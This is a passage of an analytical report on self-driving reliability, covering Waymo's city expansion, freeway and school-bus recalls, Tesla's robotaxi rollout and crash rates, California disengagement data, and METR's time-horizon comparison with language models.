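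Before widening the domain, Waymo's engineers write a safety case, a structured argument that the cars will be acceptably safe under stated conditions, with evidence for each claim. In a safety case for freeways, they might claim that a car can still reach a safe stop if its main computer fails at 65 mph. They would then have to support that claim with tests on a closed track and in simulation. A written argument makes known hazards harder to overlook, because reviewers can ask for missing evidence, but it protects much less against hazards that nobody thought to include.

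### Cities and weekly rides

San Francisco, Waymo's second city, had hills, fog and double-parked vans that the Phoenix suburbs mostly lacked. Waymo switched to a new car there, with its fifth-generation sensors. It offered driverless rides to selected members of the public in 2022, started charging in 2023 and dropped the waiting list in 2024. Los Angeles followed in 2024. Waymo then grew much faster, as the table shows.

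| Date | Cities with driverless public rides | Paid rides per week |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 3: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles | 50,000 |
| August 2024 | 3 | 100,000 |
| April 2025 | 4: Austin added | 250,000 |
| Early February 2026 | 6: Atlanta and Miami added | over 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 10: Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando added | 500,000 |
| September 2026 | 14: Nashville, Denver, San Diego and Tampa added | no national figure published |
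| November 2026 | 15: probably Las Vegas added | over 500,000 |

The figures showing a rise from 50,000 to 500,000 weekly rides come from Waymo's own announcements, which Oh recounts in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* has the April 2025 figure, and Waymo (2026) gave the February 2026 figure when it announced new funding.

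The best count of Waymo's cities for September 2026 is 14, though counts range from 13 to 15. Waymo opened Denver, San Diego and Tampa on the first of that month, which brought the total to 14 according to *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* (Holt, 2026) and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, Herger (2026) wrote 13 but listed 14 in his table, so the 13 looks like a mistake. He then reached 15 by counting San José separately from San Francisco, though both are in the same Bay Area service. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) also gives 15, for November, but probably for a different reason, since it lists Las Vegas among Waymo's recent additions.

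In all of these counts, a city with a few dozen cars has the same weight as one with a thousand. More than 2,600 of the roughly 3,800 cars in Herger's table were in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had only dozens each.

The latest official ride figure is barely higher than the one from March. Waymo claimed "over half a million trips each week" in a November statement quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). A December report, UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, still puts the figure at more than 500,000.

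Herger's estimate of about four million rides a month, or over 900,000 a week, is almost certainly too high. He started from 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area alone. But Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that all of California had 1.53 million in September, including rides in Los Angeles, which had 900 or more cars. That is about 357,000 rides a week. California had about 57% of the cars in Herger's table, so if cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total was around 630,000 a week.

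On that estimate, growth slowed considerably. Weekly rides doubled about every six and a half months between May 2024 and March 2026, and at that pace they would have passed 900,000 in September. Waymo had hoped to reach a million by the end of the year. It added four cities between March and September, but new cities with few cars don't add many rides.

### Whether the tenth city took less time than the second

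Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco 25 months after it did in Phoenix. It opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on the same day in February 2026, about a month after Miami. The blog Live in the Future pointed out that this was more new markets than Waymo had opened in its first four years of commercial operation.

The gaps between launches exaggerate how much easier the work became, though. A company with enough staff can prepare four cities at once and open them all on the same day, even if each takes as long as earlier cities did. A better measure of the work in one city is the time from the first tests with an empty driver's seat to the first public rides. That took about three years in Phoenix, eight months in San Francisco, and a year in both Los Angeles and Austin. It took about two months in Miami and about three months in the four cities that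 opened in February 2026.

So this last stage of testing did go two or three times faster in the tenth city than in the second. The whole process takes longer, because Waymo has to map the streets and test with employees at the wheel before it can leave the driver's seat empty. It announced its plans for Denver a year before opening there, and for Tampa about nine months before.

Part of the saving must come from reusing software that could already drive, since a car that has learned to deal with cyclists in San Francisco doesn't have to start again in Dallas. Waymo's growing use of learned models in place of hand-written rules may have helped too. But Dallas is probably easier to drive in than San Francisco, most of the cities are warm, and many of the newer services began in only 50 or 60 square miles. If Waymo has been leaving the hardest places for last, its pace in 2026 is a poor guide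 to how quickly it can open the rest.

The last stage of opening a city now takes Waymo only months, which makes Patel's comparison between new kinds of work and new cities more encouraging than it sounded in 2025. But Waymo's record doesn't establish how closely one job resembles another.

### Freeways, snow and airports

Waymo took much longer to add freeways than to add new cities. Its employees began riding in driverless cars on Phoenix freeways in January 2024, but public rides on freeways didn't begin until November 2025, five years after the Phoenix service opened. Although freeways have no pedestrians or traffic lights, a car at 65 mph covers 95 feet every second, and stopping in its lane when the software is unsure can be more dangerous than carrying on.

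Construction zones caused the most trouble. On 18 May 2026 seven cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker. Waymo took its cars off freeways and recalled its whole fleet of 3,871 vehicles. Because Waymo owns all its cars, a recall of this kind means formally notifying the federal regulator and updating the software, and nobody has to bring a car to a garage. In its filing, Waymo listed two possible causes, that the software might fail to recognise the construction zone or that it might put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The second is hard to correct safely, because a car that never crosses a line of cones may be worse at avoiding other hazards.

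Waymo also seems to have lost passengers because of the pause. Hubbard found that weekly rides in California fell from about 315,000 in June to 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September after the cars had returned to the freeways. He thinks the pause is a likely explanation, though the figures are not enough to prove it.

The update did not solve the problem. Waymo reported eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. On 5 November three cars entered an active construction zone near Burlingame. The next day another moved to pass police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, according to an Associated Press report in The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California barred Waymo's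 driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. Its second freeway recall covered 4,488 cars. On 20 November Waymo was still working on the fix, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

These incidents were rare for any single car. Hubbard reports that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California from July to September. If its cars elsewhere drove as much, the fleet covered about 25 million miles in the 40 days to 9 November, or one closed-lane incident every 2.3 million miles. The rate per freeway mile must be higher, because the cars drove many of those miles on ordinary streets. A failure that rare would have had about a 3% chance of showing up in the 65,000 driverless miles before the 2020 opening. By the autumn of 2026,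 the fleet was driving enough to have one every four days.

There is less evidence about snow. Denver is the only one of the 14 cities with long snowy winters, and service there opened on 1 September, so its first winter had barely begun by December. In November 2025 Waymo announced plans for San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa, Detroit and Minneapolis. A year later it had opened in the three warm cities but apparently not in the two northern ones. Snow is an obvious explanation, although local law might also have delayed them.

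Waymo expects new hardware to help in bad weather. The Los Angeles Times describes its new van, the Ojai, as better equipped for extreme weather. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said it is the first vehicle with Waymo's sixth-generation system. Washenko (2026), in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*, reported that Waymo made the Ojai available to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August, but service in those cities can't show how well the van drives in snow.

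Waymo's expansion to airports has been slow for reasons other than its driving software. Waymo has served Phoenix's main airport since late 2022, but in November 2026 it still couldn't take passengers to or from Los Angeles International. The airport's operator had said it would admit the robotaxis once the airport's automated train was finished. The Los Angeles Times reports that the train will open in February 2027 at the earliest.

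### School buses, floods and a child in Santa Monica

When an American school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, drivers behind it must stop and wait. In 2025, Waymo filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a bus but set off again before its lights had gone off or its stop arm had folded away. Waymo also mentions features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, and these features may have contributed to the problem.

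The school district in Austin recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses in the first months of the 2025–26 school year. According to The Robot Report, a student was still in the road in one case. Five cases came after Waymo had assured the district that new software would fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, and Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo would agree. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused because it believed its latest updates were good enough.

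Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, included two more incidents in Austin, on January 12 and 14, 2026, in an investigation. According to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a remote worker had wrongly confirmed in one January case that the way was clear. Better driving software might not have been enough to prevent that incident.

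In November 2026 the regulator opened a review of whether the fix had worked. Most of the violations it was examining happened after Waymo finished the update, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, another Reuters report, published in The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That suggests improvement, but a citation requires someone to see and report the car, so violations may have continued unnoticed.

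Waymo had shared the roads around Phoenix with school buses for years before the school-bus recall, but the recall covers only software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. The August update therefore probably introduced the fault or made it worse. If so, engineers do more than work through a fixed list of rare cases. They can also lose part of a nine they have already gained, and an update will spread the mistake through a large fleet to every city within days.

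Another weakness was how the software handled flooded roads. In April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in anyway, Head Topics reports. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes the fault as limited to faster roads, where a car "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to a copy of the official entry, *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026).

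Waymo had no permanent remedy when it announced the recall. By 20 April it had tightened its weather limits and changed its maps as a temporary measure, according to NHTSA. This reduced the operating domain and left the bad decision in the software. It wasn't enough, either. In May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were still entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. (The same report mentions a power cut in San Francisco that left Waymo's cars stranded.)

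Another failure needed an even less likely combination of events. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo stopped at a junction when a police officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a collision, according to AutoSpies. A human driver would remember that the officer had told them to wait. Testing might miss this failure because the car obeyed the signal correctly and went wrong only when it lost sight of the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, almost six months after the collision.

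In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl outside a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Head Topics reports that she had climbed out of a car in a line of stopped traffic and that the Waymo was travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. Waymo says its car braked to below 6 mph before hitting her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

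Even if Waymo is right about the braking, the car may have been going too fast before the girl appeared. On a dry road, a car braking hard needs about 12 feet to stop from 17 mph and about four feet from 10 mph. Many parents driving past a school at drop-off time would slow to 10 mph because a child might step out. The regulator is investigating whether Waymo's car was cautious enough for the time and place. Waymo's cars broke a definite rule in the school-bus cases, but this car was within the speed limit, so engineers would first have to decide how slowly it should have been going.

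## Tesla's path from driver assistance to robotaxis

Waymo removed the human driver early, from a few cars in one suburb, and then spent years expanding the area where they ran. Tesla first sold software that owners could use almost anywhere as long as they watched the road, and left removing the driver for last. Its first public rides with nobody aboard to take over came in January 2026, more than nine years after it released a video of a car that seemed to drive itself.

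### Cameras and millions of owners

Tesla's main driver-assistance package, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, brakes and changes lanes on city streets and freeways. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system, and Tesla now calls it "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The software relies on cameras, so it has to infer distances from images, whereas lidar measures them. It also identifies lanes and kerbs as the car drives, without the detailed maps that Waymo's staff build. Tesla trains it largely end to end, meaning one neural network learns to turn camera images into steering and braking. Much of the training data comes from owners' cars, which can save a clip when, for example, a driver suddenly takes over.

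The best argument for this approach is the amount of driving it can draw on. Tesla has over three million vehicles in the United States, and their owners drive them by hand for more than 30 billion miles a year. At that rate, they match Waymo's rider-only total through June 2026 in a little over three days. A situation that occurs once every 100 million miles should have come up about three times in Waymo's total, but should come up about 300 times a year for Tesla's owners. If gaining nines depends mostly on finding rare cases, Tesla has by far the best chance of finding them.

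Tesla's cars should also be cheap. Tesla has invited a few customers to buy the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, for $29,990 plus a compulsory $299 a month, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). A price offered to a few buyers may not cover the cost of making the car. If the software became good enough, an update could also turn cars that people already own into robotaxis, so Tesla would not have to build the whole fleet itself.

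Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, told investors in July 2026 that the time needed to launch in a new city would "trend towards zero" until the service covered whole states. He mocked "so-called experts" for insisting on lidar, radar and detailed maps, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*.

The 30 billion miles of human driving are less useful than the total suggests, because most are uneventful and Tesla can collect and use only a small part of the data. A clip of a person getting through a confusing junction shows what that person did, but not what the software would have done or how it would have recovered from its own mistake. Waymo's much smaller record shows what its software did and how it recovered from its mistakes.

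Relying on cameras also has a drawback, because low sun or heavy fog can affect every camera on the car at once. Musk usually answers that people drive with their eyes, and that software has trouble choosing between sensors when their readings conflict. The crash reports are inconclusive. In August 2026 a Cybercab with a safety monitor aboard drove into a large water-filled pothole, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). But Waymo's cars, which have lidar and radar, have also driven into floodwater.

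The lack of detailed maps may matter near schools. In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted speed limit in active school zones, and the agency opened a review in October, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). The petition's only evidence is three video links, and NHTSA has not decided whether to investigate further. If the allegation is true, a map that marked school zones would probably have helped.

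Converting owners' cars has already proved difficult. Tesla has told people who bought FSD for cars with an older computer, HW3, that their hardware cannot run it unsupervised, and it has announced no clear plan for upgrades, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). Tesla aims to launch unsupervised FSD on newer cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the areas where its robotaxis already run.

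### Musk's promises and what happened

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has attached dates to driverless service for a decade.

| Date | Claim or promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A video shows a Tesla driving itself, with a person in the seat for legal reasons only | Owners got driver assistance |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020, and roughly 1,300 to 1,500 by late 2026 |
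| January 2025 | Paid rides in Austin in June with nobody in the car | Rides began in June in about ten cars, with safety monitors aboard |
| July 2025 | Service for half the US population by the end of the year | Service in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with an employee in each car |
| December 2025 | No safety monitors in Austin within three weeks | First rides without one on 22 January 2026 |
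| January 2026 | Seven more metropolitan areas by the end of June | Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa by late July, but not Phoenix or Las Vegas |

*Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs) reports the promise about half the population and lists the seven areas. Electrek reported the promise about three weeks.

The 2016 video was less impressive than it looked. Elluswamy testified in a lawsuit in 2022 that Tesla had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand, that drivers had taken over during practice runs, and that a test car had hit a fence while parking itself. Karpathy's perfect ride in Palo Alto at least showed him one complete, unedited trip, while viewers of Tesla's video saw only the attempt that worked and could learn almost nothing from it about how often the car would succeed.

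Musk's forecasts improved as driverless service got closer. Almost none of the million robotaxis he predicted had appeared six years after the deadline, but rides with no employee aboard came only seven months late. He missed the three-week target by about three weeks. The exception was his promise to reach half the population, which depended on expanding the service as well as making the software reliable.

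### From ten cars to six metropolitan areas

Tesla's Austin service began in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Tesla then had no unsupervised miles, while Waymo had just passed 100 million (Fortune, 2025). Many cars still had monitors after January 2026. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet finally seemed to be running without monitors.

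Tesla opened in Dallas in April 2026 and in four more metropolitan areas by late July. Waymo took 25 months to go from its first public driverless service to its second, so Tesla expanded much faster at this stage. But its new service areas were small and probably easy to drive in. Reuters, as quoted by Live in the Future, described the ones in Miami, Houston, Orlando and Tampa as "limited to less-trafficked neighborhoods outside the city centers". The Miami zone mostly covers West Miami and a strip towards two other suburbs, UA.News reports, and within these zones the cars mostly avoid highways.

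Some early trips also went badly without a crash. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a Reuters reporter in Dallas needed nearly two hours to travel about five miles, a trip that would normally take 20 minutes. Other cars dropped passengers 15 minutes away from destinations inside the service area.

When Tesla removed the human driver, it shrank the operating domain, much as Waymo had. Owners can use FSD under their own supervision almost anywhere in the country, while the driverless version began in parts of one city and then spread to parts of others. Tesla may need less preparation for each new area than Waymo does, but so far it has also had to expand city by city.

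In the Bay Area, Tesla still has a safety driver in every car because it has no California permit for driverless rides. It has logged 562 miles of autonomous testing in the state since 2016, while Waymo logged more than 13 million before getting its commercial permit there, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026). Owners' supervised miles don't count towards Tesla's total.

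Tesla's fleet grew quickly in the second half of 2026. When Texas made its register of driverless vehicles public in late May, Tesla had 42 on it, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that Tesla had 1,507 by 17 November, compared with Waymo's 1,321. But a registered car may not be carrying passengers, and in early December a crowd-sourced tracker counted just over 1,300 Tesla robotaxis across all states, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

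Mileage is a better measure of how much the cars are used. Tesla's count of miles with no employee aboard rose from 3.11 million on 18 October to 3.64 million a week later, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). That is about 75,000 miles a day, roughly an eighth of what Waymo's fleet was probably driving then. More than two-thirds of Tesla's miles were in Austin.

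On 2 December Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari couldn't tell whether the total included supervised miles. If it didn't, the cars must have averaged about 167,000 miles a day since late October, more than double their earlier pace. The fleet was growing, so that might be possible, but it seems more likely that Tesla counted some miles driven with an employee aboard.

### Tesla's crashes per mile

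By mid-January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin. EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) divides an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 to get the rate in its title. Tesla had not published its mileage through mid-January, so Electrek, in an article quoted by DSHR's Blog (2026), extrapolated it from the roughly 700,000 paid miles Tesla showed through November. The cars carried a safety monitor for almost all of those miles.

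Tesla's Robotaxis had too few crashes to show a clear trend, though Electrek wrote that the crash rate was getting worse. ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* gave an early count of four crashes in 250,000 miles, or one per 62,500 miles. Jacobs reports nine in about 500,000 miles, or one per roughly 55,000. A difference of one crash could have changed which rate was higher.

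Comparing Tesla's robotaxi crash rate with the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers is misleading, because robotaxi companies have to report contacts that nobody would call the police about. Several news sites made this comparison, using a human rate of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, which made the robotaxis look almost nine times as bad. EVWire (2026) collected the 17 reports that Tesla had filed for Austin by March 2026, after Tesla stopped redacting them. The average speed was 5.9 mph, and in several cases another vehicle, a scooter, a bus or a pedicab had hit a stopped Tesla.

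Human drivers have many such bumps too, but few appear in police data. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported to the police. If 60% of all human crashes went unreported, the true rate would be one every 200,000 miles, the adjusted figure Jacobs gives. That rate probably still leaves out most bumps at walking pace, and it includes many freeway miles, where drivers crash less often per mile than in town.

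Waymo's record shows that the police figure is a poor baseline for judging robotaxis. ArenaEV counts 1,267 Waymo crashes in 125 million miles, or about one every 98,000 miles, which by that figure would be five times the human rate. Yet Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment than human drivers would have over the same distance in the same cities, so most of the extra crashes in the robotaxi count must be minor.

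Comparing Tesla's one crash in 57,000 miles with Waymo's one in 98,000 is fairer, since both companies report under the same federal order. The difference is about a quarter of a nine. The comparison probably favors Tesla, because its monitors could prevent crashes and its cars drove in a smaller area. But Tesla's 14 crashes are too few for a precise rate. They are consistent with an underlying rate anywhere between one crash in 34,000 miles and one in 105,000.

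In July 2026 Elluswamy announced "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised miles, with Tesla deciding what counted as notable. He also said that any reported incidents involved others hitting a stationary Tesla. That conflicts with a collision with a tree stump in Houston in May, unless he excluded it because a remote operator was driving. DSHR's Blog repeats the criticism that 380,000 miles was less than 0.2% of Waymo's driverless total. The distance is also too short to show much about injury risk. Tesla later estimated that human drivers would cause 9.1 injury crashes in 3.1 million miles, and at that rate they would have about a one-in-three chance of driving 380,000 miles without any.

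Tesla's first Robotaxi Safety Report, published in October, is stronger evidence. It covers the 3.1 million miles driven up to 18 October and reports no injuries, no airbag deployments, and no pedestrians or cyclists hit. If the estimate of 9.1 is right, luck can't explain a true zero. But Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. This rule excludes, for example, a crash that sent someone to hospital after another vehicle pushed an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign. The comparison is sound only if Tesla applied the same rule to the human drivers.

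A federal report from September describes a Model Y that drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph. One of its two riders later said they had sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. It isn't clear why Tesla's injury count leaves this out, though a monitor may have been aboard, or Tesla may not consider hitting a pothole a collision.

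By autumn the federal data included 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes, some with safety monitors aboard and some without. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), by a critical analyst, counts 24 crashes in driverless cars over nearly two million miles to the end of September. That is about one every 80,000 miles, a somewhat lower rate than with monitors aboard.

Tesla's driverless cars appear to have crashed about half as often per mile in August and September as they had up to the end of July, a gain of 0.3 nines. Crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, which Motorhead calls a surge, but the cars were also driving much more. They had covered 380,000 miles by 22 July and passed a million by 3 September, according to Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. If they had reached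 about 450,000 miles by the end of July, they crashed once every 50,000 miles up to then and once every 100,000 in the following two months. These figures are rough, and late reports could still change the result.

AutoGuide gives a median speed of 1 mph across the 43 crash reports, with none on a highway, and the fastest was at 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026). Low speeds are safer for passengers, but driving only on slow streets doesn't show how the software would perform on a freeway.

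### Failures that a supervising driver hides

Tesla reports a much lower crash rate for its driver assistance than for its robotaxis. In the third quarter of 2025 it reported one crash every 6.36 million miles with the software engaged, compared with one every 963,000 miles for Teslas driven without it. The first figure is about 110 times the robotaxis' 57,000 miles per crash. Much of that difference arises because the driver-assistance figure mainly counts crashes serious enough to set off an airbag and includes many highway miles.

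Even a perfect count of supervised crashes would not show how the software performs alone. Suppose a program would crash every 50,000 miles on its own, and attentive drivers prevent 99 out of 100 of those crashes. It will then crash once every five million miles under supervision. Suppose a better program would crash every 500,000 miles on its own, but its drivers trust it more and prevent only nine out of ten crashes. Its supervised record will be the same, even though the software is one nine better.

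To tell the two programs apart, we would need to know how often drivers took over and what would have happened if they hadn't. Some owners log their takeovers. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, has used such logs to estimate how fast the software improves. But these owners are volunteers, and their takeovers are as hard to interpret as the disengagements that companies used to report to California.

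Tesla's *Article 39*, a summary of its safety studies, compares Teslas using FSD with Teslas driven manually, so at least the same equipment records both groups. It reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic braking. This may well mean that drivers are safer with FSD than without it. But owners choose when to use the software and can switch it off when the road gets difficult, so the manual group may include more of the difficult miles.

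Drivers don't catch all of the system's mistakes either. Tesla reported 236 crashes with driver assistance engaged for July 2026, four of them fatal, up from 135 in March, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). Without the miles driven each month, we can't tell whether the crash rate rose. Tesla also redacted the crash descriptions, so outsiders can't see which mistakes the drivers failed to correct.

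### What would vindicate Tesla's approach

Tesla is betting that cameras are enough for safe driving and that training on data from its whole fleet can replace local preparation. Cameras could prove sufficient even if local preparation is still needed.

Supporting the case for cameras will take many more driverless miles, a count of every injury crash regardless of who made contact first, and a human benchmark from the same streets. At the benchmark rate for crashes with a serious injury or death, human drivers would have about an even chance of completing Tesla's first 3.1 million miles without one. At its late-October pace, Tesla would add about 27 million miles in a year. Those miles also need to include conditions in which cameras might work less well. About 28% of the first 3.1 million miles were at night, but less than 4% were in rain, and Tesla has so far provided little evidence from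 freeways or busy city centres.

Elluswamy's claim about launch times is easier to check. To confirm it, Tesla would have to bring cars to an unfamiliar city and open most of it within a few weeks, with no employees aboard. Remote operators would also have to drive the cars only rarely, since otherwise the service would still depend on human drivers. By October 2026, Tesla had been testing in Phoenix and Las Vegas for months without opening in either city, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026).

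If Tesla does this in dozens of cities with the same software, its nine-year wait will look like a one-time delay, and Patel's hope that general ability carries over to new work will have a good precedent. If Tesla still has to open each city one neighbourhood at a time, it will have needed the local work despite 30 billion miles a year of other people's driving.

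## Does each further nine take the same time?

Under Karpathy's rule, each nine takes the same amount of work. Self-driving companies don't publish how much work each nine took, so outsiders can only measure time. If the rule holds, a company that keeps growing should gain each nine faster than the last.

If a company doubles its staff every year and still needs two years for every nine, each nine takes four times as much work as the last. A chart of its nines over time would still be a straight line, which someone might mistake for confirmation of Karpathy's rule.

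### California's disengagement reports

The longest public record of self-driving reliability comes from California, where companies had to report how far their test cars drove and how often the self-driving system disengaged. The table shows miles per disengagement for selected reporting years, which end in November.

| Year | Waymo | Cruise | Zoox | Nuro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 785, rising to 5,318 | – | – | – |
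| 2016 | 5,128 | – | – | – |
| 2017 | 5,596 | 1,214 | 157 | – |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 5,205 | – | – |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 | – | – |
| 2024 | – | – | – | 2,044 |
| 2025 | 19,234 | – | 60,682 | 646 |

The 2015 figures for Google's project come from eWeek. The Robot Report gives Waymo's for 2016 and 2017, and Waymo (2019) published its own for 2018. The 2017 figure for Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, comes from Insurance Journal (2018). Zoox's 2017 figure is based on only 14 disengagements in 2,191 miles, according to CDRInfo. The 2020 row comes from *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021). Consumer Watchdog, a group campaigning against Uber's plans, reported the 2024 and 2025 figures in a press release, *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

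Waymo's test cars had 174 disengagements in 3,346,709 miles in 2025. That rate is only 0.24 nines better than in 2018, and the cars drove about a third fewer miles per disengagement than in 2020. At the 2018–2025 pace, a whole nine would take 29 years. Yet in those seven years Waymo removed its safety drivers and drove well over 100 million miles without them.

The other companies' figures are just as odd. Zoox gained 2.6 nines in eight years, or about one every three years, and ended up with three times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo. Nuro lost half a nine in one year. Both companies' figures probably don't reflect how well their cars drove.

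One problem is that companies decide which disengagements to count. Hawkins, a transport journalist, described Waymo's 2016 figure as a rate of "safety-related" disengagements, so someone at Waymo had to judge which takeovers affected safety. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements a "messy" statistic because different teams report different things. Claims Journal (2020) reported that by early 2020 Waymo and Cruise were criticising the measure, even though they usually had the best numbers.

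The figures also depend on where the cars drive. The Robot Report points out that some companies test on quiet roads and others in busy city centres. A company that wants to find rare cases will keep sending its test cars wherever the software is weakest. If its engineers halve the failure rate on every street and then move the cars to streets where failures are twice as common, the reported rate will stay the same.

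Waymo's success probably distorted its figures even more. Companies didn't have to report disengagements for cars operating under a commercial deployment permit, or for tests outside California, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026). So once Waymo's software was good enough to carry paying passengers somewhere, the figures no longer included those miles. They covered only the cars, software and roads that Waymo was still testing.

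The state's totals fit this explanation. Companies reported 3.27 million miles of driverless testing in 2023, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024). A year later the figure was 0.55 million, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), although Waymo's driverless service was growing. (Cruise had also stopped driverless testing, which accounts for part of the drop.)

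The rules that replaced California's disengagement reports in April 2026 require companies to report system failures, collisions and stuck cars, depending on their permits, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). When the California DMV described the proposed rules in February, it also listed miles driven in testing and commercial service, and hard braking during tests on faster roads. The December draft required monthly failure reports for driverless testing and quarterly ones for commercial service, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*.

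These reports should be more useful because they cover the cars that carry paying passengers. With the mileage, outsiders could work out how often those cars get stuck per mile. But company staff still have to judge whether a malfunction was serious enough to report, and the new figures can't be compared with the old ones. Outsiders will need several years of the new reports to see how long a further nine takes.

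### Tesla's software and language models on one scale

METR's 50% time horizon works as a measure for both cars and language models. It is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. In Filan's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher Rein gives examples from METR's tests. Picking out the file most likely to contain a password takes a person a few seconds, writing a short script to process a table of data takes a few minutes, and repairing a neural network with scrambled internal word codes takes about eight hours.

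In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared progress across several kinds of work. For driving, it counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. The data came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines owner surveys with records from two apps. METR left out software versions with few miles, gave city and highway miles equal weight, and converted distance to time by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways.

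METR then multiplied the average time between disengagements by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If a car disengages every 100 minutes on average and is equally likely to do so at any moment, half of the stretches between disengagements will last at least 69 minutes.

By this measure, Tesla's software improved at about 0.6 doublings a year. Language models' horizons in software, mathematics and science questions doubled every two to six months. A tenfold gain takes 3.32 doublings, so at these rates it would take Tesla about 5.5 years and language models seven to 20 months.

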